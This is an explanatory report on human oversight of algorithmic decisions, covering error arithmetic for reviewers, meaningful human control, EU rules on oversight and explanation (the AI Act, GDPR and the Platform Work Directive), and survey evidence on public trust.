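A more cautious overseer does almost no harm, but she also does little good. Even with the best possible threshold, she would remove only about one error in every 3,000 decisions. To be much more useful, she needs better information or a different set of cases.

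How much an overseer helps depends on which cases she reviews. At the parcel depot, the software got 300 of every 1,000 hazardous consignments wrong. An overseer who again corrected 60% of the software's errors and wrongly changed 10% of its correct outputs would fix 180 errors and create 70, reducing the total from 300 to 190. At these rates, she reduces errors whenever the software is wrong more than about one time in seven. Sterz and colleagues suggest selecting in advance which outputs a person should review. This arithmetic strongly supports their suggestion, provided someone knows where the errors are likely to be.

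Real decisions often have more than two possible answers, which makes the overseer's job harder. A dispatcher may correctly reject the van the software chose for a load of solvents, then choose another unsuitable van.

Some errors also do more harm than others. We can account for this by multiplying the left side of the condition by the harm from an error the overseer corrects, and the right side by the harm from an error she creates. Suppose all 1,000 decisions are refusals of benefit, and 20 of the people refused were entitled to it. The overseer with the original rates gets the money to 12 of them, but also pays 98 people who were not entitled. Her review is worthwhile if wrongly refusing someone does more than about eight times as much harm as wrongly paying someone, which is plausible when a family might lose its home.

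Suppose instead that all 1,000 decisions are approvals, 20 of them wrong. At the same rates, she stops 12 improper payments and refuses 98 people who were entitled to the money. Even someone who approved of her overriding refusals should object to this result. A benefits office could therefore let caseworkers overturn refusals on their own judgement, but require a second opinion before they overturn an approval.

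### Meaningful human control

The arithmetic measures how well a person can filter the software's mistakes, taking the software as given. Another approach, meaningful human control, considers the people and the software together, including how designers built the software. The idea comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where campaigners and several governments wanted humans to stay in control of the use of force and morally responsible for it. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) gave the idea a philosophical basis that they hoped would also apply outside the military.

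They argue that having a person in the loop is not enough, because that person may just press a button by reflex when a light comes on. They propose two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

*Tracking* requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to behave differently if the relevant facts or reasons were different. One of their examples is an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies very accurately, but only because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A fraud detector that flags claims from shared addresses might fail in the same way when hostel residents start to apply, and an overseer who checked only its past accuracy would have no warning.

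The reasons can come from designers, lawmakers or others involved, as well as from the overseer. Amazon's staffing software could respond well to the company's reasons for saving hours and still ignore a manager's reason for keeping a 67-year-old woman off a heavy station. We can't say whether the software meets the condition until we decide whose reasons are relevant, which is a moral question. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also admit that a system under meaningful human control can pursue bad goals.

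*Tracing* requires that the system's behaviour lead back to at least one person who properly understood it and their own responsibility for it. Drunk drivers who cannot control their cars at the moment of a crash are still responsible because they chose to drink. Similarly, pilots ought to check before a flight whether their aircraft's collision-avoidance system will let them do what they may need to do. Pilots also depend on engineers and inspectors, who may therefore be the ones responsible for an accident.

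Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, explains that a person named as responsible also needs suitable training and a system that makes it possible to act on that responsibility, so an organisation cannot meet this condition by naming someone alone. Kozlovski discusses Herbert, a personnel executive who rejects an applicant on the advice of a hiring system. The system is biased against Black women, but it is accredited and Herbert has good reason to think it fair. He knows he is rejecting the applicant but not that he is discriminating against her, and he could not tell her why the system scored her badly.

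A caseworker who signs a biased refusal may be in Herbert's position. If the supplier knew about the bias, or the agency could have found it by testing, they are responsible. If nobody understood the system well enough, tracing has failed even though she signed.

Kozlovski's own objection to the theory is that reasons do not always settle a choice. Someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist may find that neither is better, but that they are not exactly equal either. The same could happen when a warehouse manager has to move one of two willing workers and there are good reasons for choosing either. If the software recommends one and the manager picks the other, she has not corrected an error, but her choice should not be counted as a false override either.

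*Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health*, a review of the health literature, found the tracing condition in 17 of the works it covered and the tracking condition in 12, but no consistent view of which conditions are essential.

### Who takes the blame

If oversight often fails, a rule that requires it could make things worse. Green (2022) makes this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which surveys 41 such policies. The policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, but Green argues that the evidence suggests they mostly cannot. In Green's view, the policies therefore make faulty or controversial algorithms look acceptable without fixing them, give agencies and the public a false sense of security, and let agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility by blaming the person who was meant to catch the error.

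The agency in the signal-detection example could truthfully say that a person had reviewed all 1,000 decisions, even though her review had raised the number of errors from 20 to 106. Agencies tend to introduce software because they believe it outperforms their staff, and then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. Hindi's *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (2025) reports that Green told the Financial Times that overseers are also often "on a tight schedule".

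The researcher Madeleine Elish calls an operator in this position a "moral crumple zone", a term that EDPS also uses. The operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green wants it to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. He then wants the public to be able to review that justification. This would shift the burden of proof from the caseworker to the agency, which, unlike the caseworker, can still cancel the project. Green doesn't conclude that agencies should simply remove the human.

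Sterz and colleagues think the evidence is more mixed than critics such as Green suggest, since operators have sometimes caught a system's errors. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, accepts that overseers are fallible and argues that institutions should plan for it. Democracies already use elections, courts and juries to guard against the possibility that people in power are incompetent or corrupt, and these safeguards give citizens better grounds for trust.

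Laux distinguishes overseers who help to make the original decision, such as a caseworker with a draft, from those who can only correct it later, such as an auditor or an appeal body. Both may lack competence or have the wrong incentives. To deal with this, he proposes six principles:

- Agencies should justify their use of AI and test whether their overseers are effective.
- Auditors should rotate, so that they do not become too close to the companies they audit.
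- Groups should make some decisions together.
- No single oversight body should have too much power.
- People should be able to appeal, and to hold overseers to account.
- Agencies should publish how their oversight works and how well it performs.

Group decisions could help the overseer in the signal-detection example. Suppose she can only flag a decision, and two more reviewers with the same hit and false-override rates must agree before anyone reverses it. If all three judge independently, they will correct about 4 of the 20 errors and create about 1, leaving about 17. The two extra reviewers would make only about 127 checks between them for every 1,000 decisions, because they would see only cases already flagged.

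The number of errors left depends on how many people review the decisions and how they reach a verdict. With only one extra reviewer, about 23 errors would remain, still more than with the software alone. If three people reviewed everything and decided by majority vote, about 34 would remain. Laux himself warns that groups need carefully chosen voting rules and can amplify their members' mistakes.

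Laux's principles can also conflict. Rotating auditors makes them harder to capture, but it may remove them just as they are learning the system. Laux expects the principles to improve incentives more reliably than competence. He also thinks it is easier to agree on what counts as a good result for safety than for fairness.

Green and Laux agree on more than their titles suggest, since Laux includes Green's demand for evidence in his first principle. They differ mainly in how much they think better-designed oversight can achieve once an agency has chosen a system. The calculation for three reviewers supports Laux only if the reviewers are independent. Three caseworkers who work from the same misread payslip will probably agree with one another and with the software.

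## What the law requires of human oversight and explanation

Three European Union laws contain most of the rules on human oversight in a benefits office or on a delivery platform. The AI Act requires organisations to arrange human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts important decisions that software makes alone. The Platform Work Directive adds duties for companies that organise work through an app, such as food delivery services.

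### Which systems are high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that EU safety law covers, or because its intended purpose appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe the list as exhaustive. A use that isn't on it is not high-risk under Annex III until the Commission formally adds it.

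Annex III includes systems that public authorities, or companies working for them, use to judge who is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. This covers software that drafts a caseworker's decisions and software that demands repayment of overpaid benefits. Software that picks tax returns for examination is generally not covered, because the Act does not treat a tax office's administrative work as law enforcement and the list does not otherwise mention tax. Building permits are not on the list either.

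In employment, the list of high-risk systems covers those that make decisions affecting the terms of a working relationship, allocate tasks on the basis of individual behaviour or personal traits, or monitor and evaluate performance. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) notes that routine operational tools can fall outside it. An app that saves the best jobs for couriers who rarely refuse one is high-risk, but one that offers each job to the nearest courier may not be, unless it also sets pay or rates the couriers.

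Much route and stock optimisation falls outside these rules because it deals with parcels, shelves and streets and does not evaluate people. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, also largely rules out treating routing software as a safety component just because a bad route might endanger a driver. It explains that software has a safety function only if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, and that performance optimisation and service efficiency do not qualify. But the amended definition, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), still includes components whose failure endangers people.

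These boundaries can have odd effects. Amazon's staffing software would probably fall outside Annex III in Europe if it used only parcel volumes and headcounts. If Amazon responded to the complaint about punishing shifts by adding data on each worker's strength or age, the software would be allocating tasks by personal traits and would become high-risk. A change meant to help workers would therefore bring stricter rules, which makes some sense because software that uses workers' ages can also discriminate by age.

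According to the Commission's draft, a system's intended purpose determines whether it is high-risk, so a supplier cannot avoid that class just by adding a human reviewer. Human oversight is one of the requirements for high-risk systems. Suppliers can claim an exemption for software that does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, such as sorting scanned documents by date. The software that misread a claimant's payslip would probably not qualify, because its figure feeds the draft decision and the Commission would assess the linked components as one system. The exemption never covers profiling, which means automatically evaluating personal aspects such as someone's reliability or performance at work.

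### What Articles 14 and 26 require

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
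- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe stop.

The list in Article 14 covers two of the conditions that Sterz and colleagues proposed for effective oversight, causal power and epistemic access. It addresses self-control and fitting intentions less fully. A caseworker who knows about automation bias can still rely too much on the system when she is tired, and nothing in the article prevents her office from rewarding her for speed.

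The article also gives no way to measure whether oversight works. An overseer whose corrections raise the number of errors from 20 to 106 could still have all five abilities. In *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025) share Green's doubts about whether people can oversee algorithms well, and criticise the Act for naming no measure of fairness. An overseer who suspects discrimination therefore has no legal benchmark to compare the results with.

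Article 26 applies to deployers, the organisations that use a system. They must follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the system presents a serious risk, they must suspend it and alert the developer. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, and deployers must tell people when such a system makes or helps make decisions about them.

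"Support" could include enough time to read a file, but the article sets no minimum. An office that allowed four minutes per claim could argue that it complied, and a regulator would have to show that four minutes was too little for those claims.

The Omnibus weakened a separate duty on training. The AI Act originally required organisations to ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it. Now they need only take measures to help staff develop that knowledge. Article 26 still requires them to train the people who oversee high-risk systems.

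The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules, because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for Annex III systems would have applied. Articles 14 and 26 now apply to those systems from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

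Most of the requirements do not apply directly to AI in warehouse robots, because the Omnibus moved machinery to a different part of the Act. The Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the EU's machinery rules.

A high-risk system that is on the market before the new rules apply comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A benefits office could therefore use its existing software for more than three years before Article 14 applies to it. A delivery company's old system could in theory stay exempt indefinitely, but that will be hard if the company keeps redesigning its app.

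### When a human step is too slight to count

The GDPR already applies, and it covers ordinary rule-based programs as well as AI. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. Refusing someone a benefit would normally qualify.

Exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, when a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or when the person has explicitly consented to it. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

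Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, an office cannot avoid the article by having someone routinely approve the software's decisions. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. A caseworker who sees only the software's summary of a claim would struggle to meet that standard, even if she could freely change the result.

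Regulators enforce this rule. According to Hunton's *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers* (2026), the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026 for deactivating drivers' accounts without meaningful human involvement, and Uber has appealed. Outside the EU, Revenue NSW, which collects debts for an Australian state, faced a similar question about whether an official had really made the decisions its software issued.

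In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled on a case in which the human involved worked for a different organisation from the one that ran the software. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a person's credit score, and a lender then refused that person a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had indicated that a low score almost always led to a refusal.

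The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could demand an explanation only from the lender, which did not know how the agency had produced the score. The same gap can arise when a public agency buys risk scores from a supplier. The reasoning may also apply when a caseworker and the software are in the same office, but the Court did not decide that.

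It also did not say how strong the influence has to be. Even careful reviewers will nearly always agree with accurate software, so the rate of agreement alone cannot show how strongly the software influenced them. A regulator would also need to know which documents the reviewers opened, how long they spent, and what they did when the software was wrong.

The United Kingdom has kept the concept of meaningful human involvement but relaxed its restriction on decisions made without it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations make most significant decisions by software alone if they tell the people affected and allow them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions still apply to decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, so they would usually cover disability benefit claims. Ministers can also specify what does and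 does not count as meaningful human involvement. For many decisions that do not use sensitive data, the rules rely on people to notice that they have been treated wrongly and ask for human intervention.

### The right to an explanation

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025, the Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an explanation, in a form they could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data.

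The Court suggested that it might be enough to explain how different data would have changed the result. For example, a benefits office might write, "We recorded your monthly income as €1,900. Below €1,600, you would have qualified." A claimant who earns €1,400 could then see that something had gone wrong with her payslip, without learning how the software works. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough.

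Companies sometimes refuse such requests because they want to protect trade secrets. The Court said that these companies must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

This right applies to automated decisions of the kind Article 22 covers. If a caseworker does a real review, the claimant may lose the right to have the software's part explained, even if the software's draft strongly influenced the caseworker. Article 86 of the AI Act fills some of that gap. It applies when a decision based on the output of an Annex III system, other than one used for critical infrastructure, significantly affects someone in a way they believe has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. As Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*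 points out, this right exists even with a human in the loop.

An explanation of the system's role in a decision may not explain how the system produced its output. For example, an office could say that the software flagged a claim as risky and that a caseworker then refused it for missing documents, without saying what triggered the flag.

It is also unclear when Article 86 starts to apply. The Omnibus postponed only certain sections of the Act, and Article 86 is not in them, so on a literal reading the article has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the provision that makes Annex III systems high-risk does not apply until December 2027. A claimant who relied on Article 86 before then would probably face a dispute over whether it covered her case.

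### Couriers and the Platform Work Directive

The Platform Work Directive of 2024 gives couriers, including the self-employed, more specific protection. A human must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a courier's account. Couriers can ask the platform to explain and review other decisions that software makes or supports, such as refusing payment for a job, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks.

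Platforms must also employ enough people to oversee their systems. At least every two years, they must involve workers' representatives in evaluating how automated decisions affect the people who work for them. Overseers must have the authority to override those decisions, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing their job. Without that protection, a reviewer who could lose her job for reinstating couriers would be unlikely to reinstate many. Article 14 of the AI Act does not address this incentive.

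The directive also bars platforms from processing data about workers' emotional or psychological state, monitoring their private conversations, tracking them off duty or trying to predict whether they will join a union, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) and Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026). Algorithmic control can help couriers prove that they are employees. The Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) explains that how the work is actually done, including automated monitoring and decision-making, matters more than how the contract describes it.

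Most couriers cannot yet use these rights. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so on time, according to Europinione. 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026) reports that about ten more had finished consultations or published plans, and that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive. In late November, Human Rights Watch counted eight countries, including Germany, that had not published a draft.

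A directive binds governments, so a courier generally cannot enforce it against a private company until national law implements it. If an app deactivates a courier's account in Germany, the courier can still rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, but not on the directive's guarantee that a human will make the decision. The Commission can take countries that miss the deadline to the Court of Justice, which may fine them. In 2025 the Court fined Germany €34 million for its delay in implementing a different directive, on whistleblowers.

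### Twelve mistaken assumptions

All these rules depend on human oversight working in practice. In a briefing, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) describes 12 assumptions about oversight that it considers mistaken. The briefing does not interpret the law, but its criticism carries some weight because the EDPS will enforce the AI Act against the EU's own institutions.

| Mistaken assumption | Why it can fail |
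|---|---|
| The system will meet only the conditions its designers expected | In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky, and the driver died |
| The system will hand unusual cases to a person | Babylon Health's symptom checker missed signs of serious conditions, such as heart attacks |
| Automation does not influence human judgement | The output shapes which options the person considers |
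| If a human supervises, the decision is not automated | Police in Durham, England, often followed a tool's ratings of suspects' risk of reoffending |
| Overseers have the authority to decide | An advisory group on England's 2020 exam grades had no power to change how the regulator used its algorithm |
| People and machines work better together | Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX struggled to override its flight software in emergencies |
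| Overseers have the means to override | Advisers in Polish job centres lacked the time and guidance to do so |
| Explanations improve oversight | A plausible explanation can make a flawed model look sound |
| Oversight can make up for a poor system | Doctors using IBM's Watson for Oncology often lacked the time or understanding to challenge its advice |
| Overseers know what to do | Basque judges and police often lacked the training to interpret a tool that rates the risk of domestic violence |
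| Overseers are able to do it | In 2018 the safety driver of an Uber test car was watching a television show when it killed a pedestrian |
| Overseers have fitting intentions | Staff on Australia's Robodebt scheme had targets for the number of debt notices |

Some of these examples come from cars and aircraft, where people have seconds to react, so they are weak evidence about how a caseworker reviews a file. The Polish example is much closer to a caseworker's situation. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers could change the category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

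The EDPS recommends that when staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it made the decisions alone and design safeguards to match. This goes further than Article 22, under which review by one competent and attentive person can stop a decision from counting as automated.

The experience of the Polish advisers shows how hard the AI Act's requirement of "authority" may be to enforce. The job centres' rules gave advisers the power to override the algorithm, but some could not use it. An inspector could not have learned this from the rules alone, and would have had to ask the advisers or look at what happened to those who tried.

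## What the public says it expects, and what changes its trust

Most people say that human oversight would make them more willing to trust an AI system. But when researchers tell only one of two groups that officials will check a system's output, the groups' answers may hardly differ.

Researchers call a comparison like this a survey experiment. They decide at random who reads which description, so a clear difference between the groups' answers must come from the description. An ordinary survey only records what people already think, or what they think they would do.

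### What people expect from government AI

In 2025 the OECD asked people in its member countries to rate, from 0 to 10, how confident they were that government agencies would achieve six outcomes if they used AI in the future. In the results, published in 2026, a score of 6 or more counts as confident, 5 as neutral and 4 or less as not confident.

| Outcome | Share confident |
|---|---|
| Services better tailored to individual needs | 43% |
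| Lower costs | 42% |
| Human oversight and final authority in critical areas | 37% |
| Fair and unbiased treatment | 35% |
| Openness about how and where agencies use AI | 34% |
| Protection of personal information | 32% |

People were more confident that AI would improve services and save money than that agencies would use it fairly and openly. In Mayer and colleagues' terms for trust between people, respondents rated the state's ability somewhat above its integrity. The gap was modest, and fewer than half were confident in any single outcome.

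About 35% of respondents were not confident about any of the six outcomes, while 22% were confident about five or six. The OECD calls the first group "very skeptical", which is too strong for some of them, because the group includes anyone who answered 5 or "don't know" to every question. About a quarter of respondents gave one of those answers on a typical outcome. Half had only a general idea of what AI means, and the questionnaire's explanation gave voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri as everyday examples. Respondents who answered with Siri in mind might feel differently about software that can stop their benefits.

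Opinion on human oversight was almost evenly divided, with 36% not confident that people would keep final authority. These answers measure what respondents expect governments to do, not how much they want a human to decide or whether they would trust the decision more if one did. For example, a claimant may be certain that a caseworker will sign the refusal of her claim and still expect the refusal to be unfair.

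Among people under 30, 24% had no confidence in any outcome, compared with 41% of people aged 50 and over and 40% of those who felt they might face discrimination.

In a separate 2024 OECD survey, about 40% of respondents thought that using AI to help process and approve applications for social programmes was good for users, 25% thought it was not, and 30% were unsure. Only 44% were confident that governments would use AI to assess benefit applications only when it was safe and trustworthy to do so.

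### Why optimism follows confidence in regulation

The OECD compared respondents who were alike in age, education, country, knowledge of AI and other views about government. Those who thought their government would regulate new technologies appropriately were confident about 0.75 more of the six outcomes, on average, than those who did not. No other opinion about government was as strongly linked to optimism. There was a gap of almost the same size, 0.74, between people who could explain AI to others and people who did not know what it was.

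One explanation is that people who cannot inspect a system rely on somebody else to do it. A claimant cannot test the software in a benefits office, but she may have a view on whether the state keeps such software working properly.

People seldom base that view on knowledge of the rules. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, with funding from the consultancy KPMG. They found that 83% of people knew of no law, regulation or government policy on AI in their own country, yet 43% thought the existing rules and safeguards adequate. At least a quarter of respondents must therefore have thought the rules adequate without knowing of any.

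Much of this confidence may be a general belief that the government is competent. In the OECD data, people who expected their country to cut greenhouse gas emissions were confident in 0.39 more outcomes on average, although emissions are unrelated to benefits software. People who thought their government balanced the interests of present and future generations were confident in 0.4 more.

The wording of the questions probably strengthens the link too. The question about regulation used AI as its example of a new technology, so both questions were partly about whether the government would handle AI well.

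Gillespie and colleagues found a similar pattern in a statistical model of what predicts trust in AI. Belief in current safeguards, combined with confidence in the organisations that develop and use AI, had a coefficient of 0.62, compared with 0.23 for expected benefits and 0.11 for knowledge of AI. Cause and effect again overlap, because someone who is confident that companies will use AI in the public interest already comes close to trusting it.

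A minister should be careful about concluding that stricter rules would increase public trust. Each survey measured opinions and trust at the same time, so it cannot show which caused the other, or whether a general faith in institutions caused both. If most people have not heard of the current rules, they may not hear of new ones either.

Survey results also depend on where researchers draw the line between confidence and doubt. The OECD found that more than 40% of Norwegians have low confidence in their government's use of AI. Gillespie and colleagues found that at least 65% of people in Norway had confidence in the government to develop and use AI in the public's best interests. Much of the difference may come from people who chose the middle of the scale. Gillespie and colleagues counted "moderate", the midpoint of their five-point scale, as confidence, whereas the OECD treated its midpoint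 as neutral.

### The safeguards people say they want

Many people use AI without trusting it. In the 47-country survey, 66% of respondents used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it, according to Melbourne Business School's summary, *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*. Willingness to trust it was lower in advanced economies (39%) than in emerging ones (57%).

When Gillespie and colleagues asked what would make people more willing to trust an AI system, they found strong support for every safeguard they listed, not just human oversight. 84% agreed that it would help if a human could correct, override or challenge the output. The same share agreed about each of accuracy monitoring, staff training and laws on responsible use, and 86% agreed about a right to keep their data out of the system. Assurance by an independent third party had the least support, at 74%.

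Hardly anyone objected to human oversight, but respondents could agree with every item without making trade-offs, so their answers don't show how much accuracy, speed or money they would give up for it.

People answering this question are also predicting their own reactions. In the 17 countries surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, the share who said such safeguards would increase their trust rose from 72% to 80%. Over the same period, people in most of these countries became less willing to rely on AI. They may want more reassurance because they trust AI less, but that doesn't mean they would trust it once reassured.

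Only employees answered a more demanding question about managers' decisions on allocating work and resources, hiring, promotion and pay. They had to choose one way of dividing these decisions between humans and AI.

| Preferred division | Share of employees |
|---|---|
| Humans 100% | 14% |
| Humans 75%, AI 25% | 45% |
| Humans 50%, AI 50% | 29% |
| Humans 25%, AI 75% | 10% |
| AI 100% | 2% |

Most employees accept some role for AI but want people to have at least an equal say. It is harder to tell what they would think of a particular workplace. One Amazon worker might call staffing decisions fully human because the shift manager can refuse the software's recommendations, while another might call them three-quarters AI because the manager rarely has time to do so.

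Gillespie and colleagues report that regular AI use at work was lowest in transport and logistics, government and healthcare, at 43% to 47% of employees, compared with 85% in information technology. Employees in those three sectors also reported the fewest benefits. The researchers treat the comparison as only a rough guide because they did not select a representative sample of each industry.

They also asked only about tools that employees use intentionally. A warehouse picker whose headset tells her which aisle to visit might reasonably answer that she never uses AI. The figures may therefore describe office staff with chatbots better than people who take instructions from software. The two groups have different reasons for trust, because an office worker can close the chatbot while a picker has to follow the headset's instructions.

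The same employees who want humans in charge do not always check AI themselves. Among those who use it at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating it. Employees who trusted AI more also tended to examine its output less critically, after the researchers allowed for employees' knowledge of AI and several other factors. An organisation that depends on overseers to catch mistakes could therefore miss more of them if it campaigns to increase staff trust in the software.

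### A promised check that changed little

In *Governmental AI projects and perceived trustworthiness*, Kleizen, van Dooren and Verhoest tested whether a government could raise trust by describing its safeguards. In two survey experiments in Belgium, all participants read about three hypothetical federal AI projects: one to spot potholes, one to predict which tax returns were fraudulent, and one to follow crowds at events through their mobile phones so that ambulances could be ready. They also read that independent experts had questions about privacy and data security, and that it was not always clear why such programs reached a given decision.

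Some participants in the second experiment then read that humans would always be involved in AI-based decisions, and that civil servants who understood the technology would "thoroughly evaluate the outcomes" before anyone made a final decision. Other texts described checks for discrimination, or a secure record of everyone who had looked at the data. The first experiment used promises about legal supervision, explainable decisions and limits on data collection.

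Neither the information about human involvement nor the legal and ethical promises changed people's trust in the projects much. The texts on fairness and data security may have had a slight positive effect, but Kleizen and colleagues did not consider it robust.

People's existing beliefs predicted their answers far better. Those who worried about privacy trusted the projects less, supported them less and were less willing to provide data. Those who trusted the government or AI in general were more willing to provide data. Araujo, Brosius and colleagues surveyed 6,643 people in ten European countries for *Humans vs. AI* and likewise found that trust and political attitudes shaped views of automated decisions.

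Personal experience may also outweigh an official assurance. One Belgian respondent wrote that they had lost benefits because a computer mixed up a date between them and their mother. A paragraph about careful civil servants is unlikely to persuade someone who has had that experience, particularly if no civil servant noticed the error at the time.

In interviews, Kleizen and colleagues found a similar mismatch between governments and non-governmental organisations (NGOs). Officials and their private partners emphasised the technical, legal and ethical safeguards in each project. NGOs paid less attention to those details and judged new projects by well-known failures elsewhere. The researchers conclude that safeguards may help trust more by preventing further failures in the long run than by reassuring people when a project begins.

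This result is less discouraging than it looks, because it is sensible to be unmoved by an unsupported promise. If the paragraph about human involvement had raised trust, any agency could have benefited from printing it, whether or not its caseworkers read the drafts. This is still a problem for a conscientious agency, because its true description of a good check may read exactly like another agency's description of a bad one.

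### Choosing between two systems

Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, asked people to weigh human involvement against other things they might want. In December 2019 they showed 2,143 people in the UK pairs of imaginary systems for processing permits and asked which of each pair they preferred. Each system had a random combination of features, so one with plenty of human involvement might also be expensive or inaccurate. This let the researchers work out how much each feature affected people's choices, averaged over the others.

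All participants compared systems for work visas. About half then compared systems for parking permits based on where the applicant lived, which left officials little discretion. The rest compared systems for parking permits based on need and caring responsibilities, which left officials a great deal of discretion. The table shows, in percentage points, how changing one feature of a system affected how often people chose it.

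| Change | Visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 99% accurate instead of 80% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| Cost £100 instead of £10 | −8 | −18 | −18 |
| No appeal instead of an appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| Personal data not shared instead of shared | not tested | +7 | +8 |
| Information about the algorithm unavailable instead of available | −3 | −5 | −3 |
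| Administrator makes 75% of the decision instead of none | +4 | +3 | +1 |

For visas, the gain from much better accuracy was about four times the gain from giving an administrator most of the decision. The evidence for human involvement is even weaker for parking, where the 3-point effect passes only a lenient statistical test and the 1-point effect could easily be due to chance.

The clearest preference for human involvement therefore concerned visas, which the participants, as UK residents, would mostly not need, so they were mainly judging how the state should treat other people. Some may have wanted an official to show applicants understanding, and others may have wanted one to be stricter, but their choices are consistent with either motive.

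Where parking permits depended on need, people seemed to want only a little human involvement. They chose systems in which the administrator made 25% of the decision 4 points more often than fully automated ones, and larger human shares brought no clear gain. This is surprising, because deciding whether someone's caring duties justify a permit seems to call for human judgement. Perhaps participants feared that an official with more discretion would favour some applicants, but Horvath and colleagues did not ask for their reasons.

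Human involvement rarely made people more tolerant of a system's other faults, although the researchers had also expected that effect. Participants disliked an inaccurate algorithm about as much when an administrator made most of the decision as when the algorithm made all of it. They did mind a £100 fee less in the low-discretion parking task when humans did more of the work, perhaps because they felt they were getting something for the money.

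Human involvement mattered more to people who preferred dealing with offices in person or by phone. In the visa task, they chose fully automated systems 47% of the time and systems with the most human involvement 54% of the time. Knowledge of AI, measured with a short quiz, made no clear difference.

People cared more about being able to appeal than about human involvement in the decision. In the visa task and the low-discretion parking task, the possibility of an appeal had roughly two to four times the effect of a 75% human share. An agency with money for only one of the two might improve appeals first, which would suit applicants who know when a decision is wrong and have time to fight it. But a claimant who never learns that the software misread her payslip would benefit more from a human check before the decision.

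### Why the findings differ

A third experiment found a clearer preference for humans. According to RECENS's *New publication by Ferenc Orbán and Ádám Stefkovics* (2025), an announcement from Stefkovics's research group in Hungary, 2,100 participants read about hypothetical decisions on medical diagnoses, hiring, transport and financial investments. One group read about decisions with human involvement, and the other about decisions supported by automated AI. Participants found the decisions with human involvement more trustworthy in every area except investment. The difference was smaller among people who understood AI well or worried little about privacy.

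The Hungarian experiment is closer to a comparison of people and software than to a test of oversight. A person may prefer a human recruiter to an algorithm and still see little value in a recruiter who approves whatever the algorithm suggests. Its result is therefore not evidence that adding a reviewer to an automated system raises trust in that system.

The British and Belgian results are also closer than they first appear, because human involvement had a small effect or none in both. Side-by-side comparisons detect small effects well because participants see exactly what differs and have to choose. The Belgian participants instead read about a broad government programme and gave their opinion of it, so their existing views of government, AI and privacy could influence their answers more.

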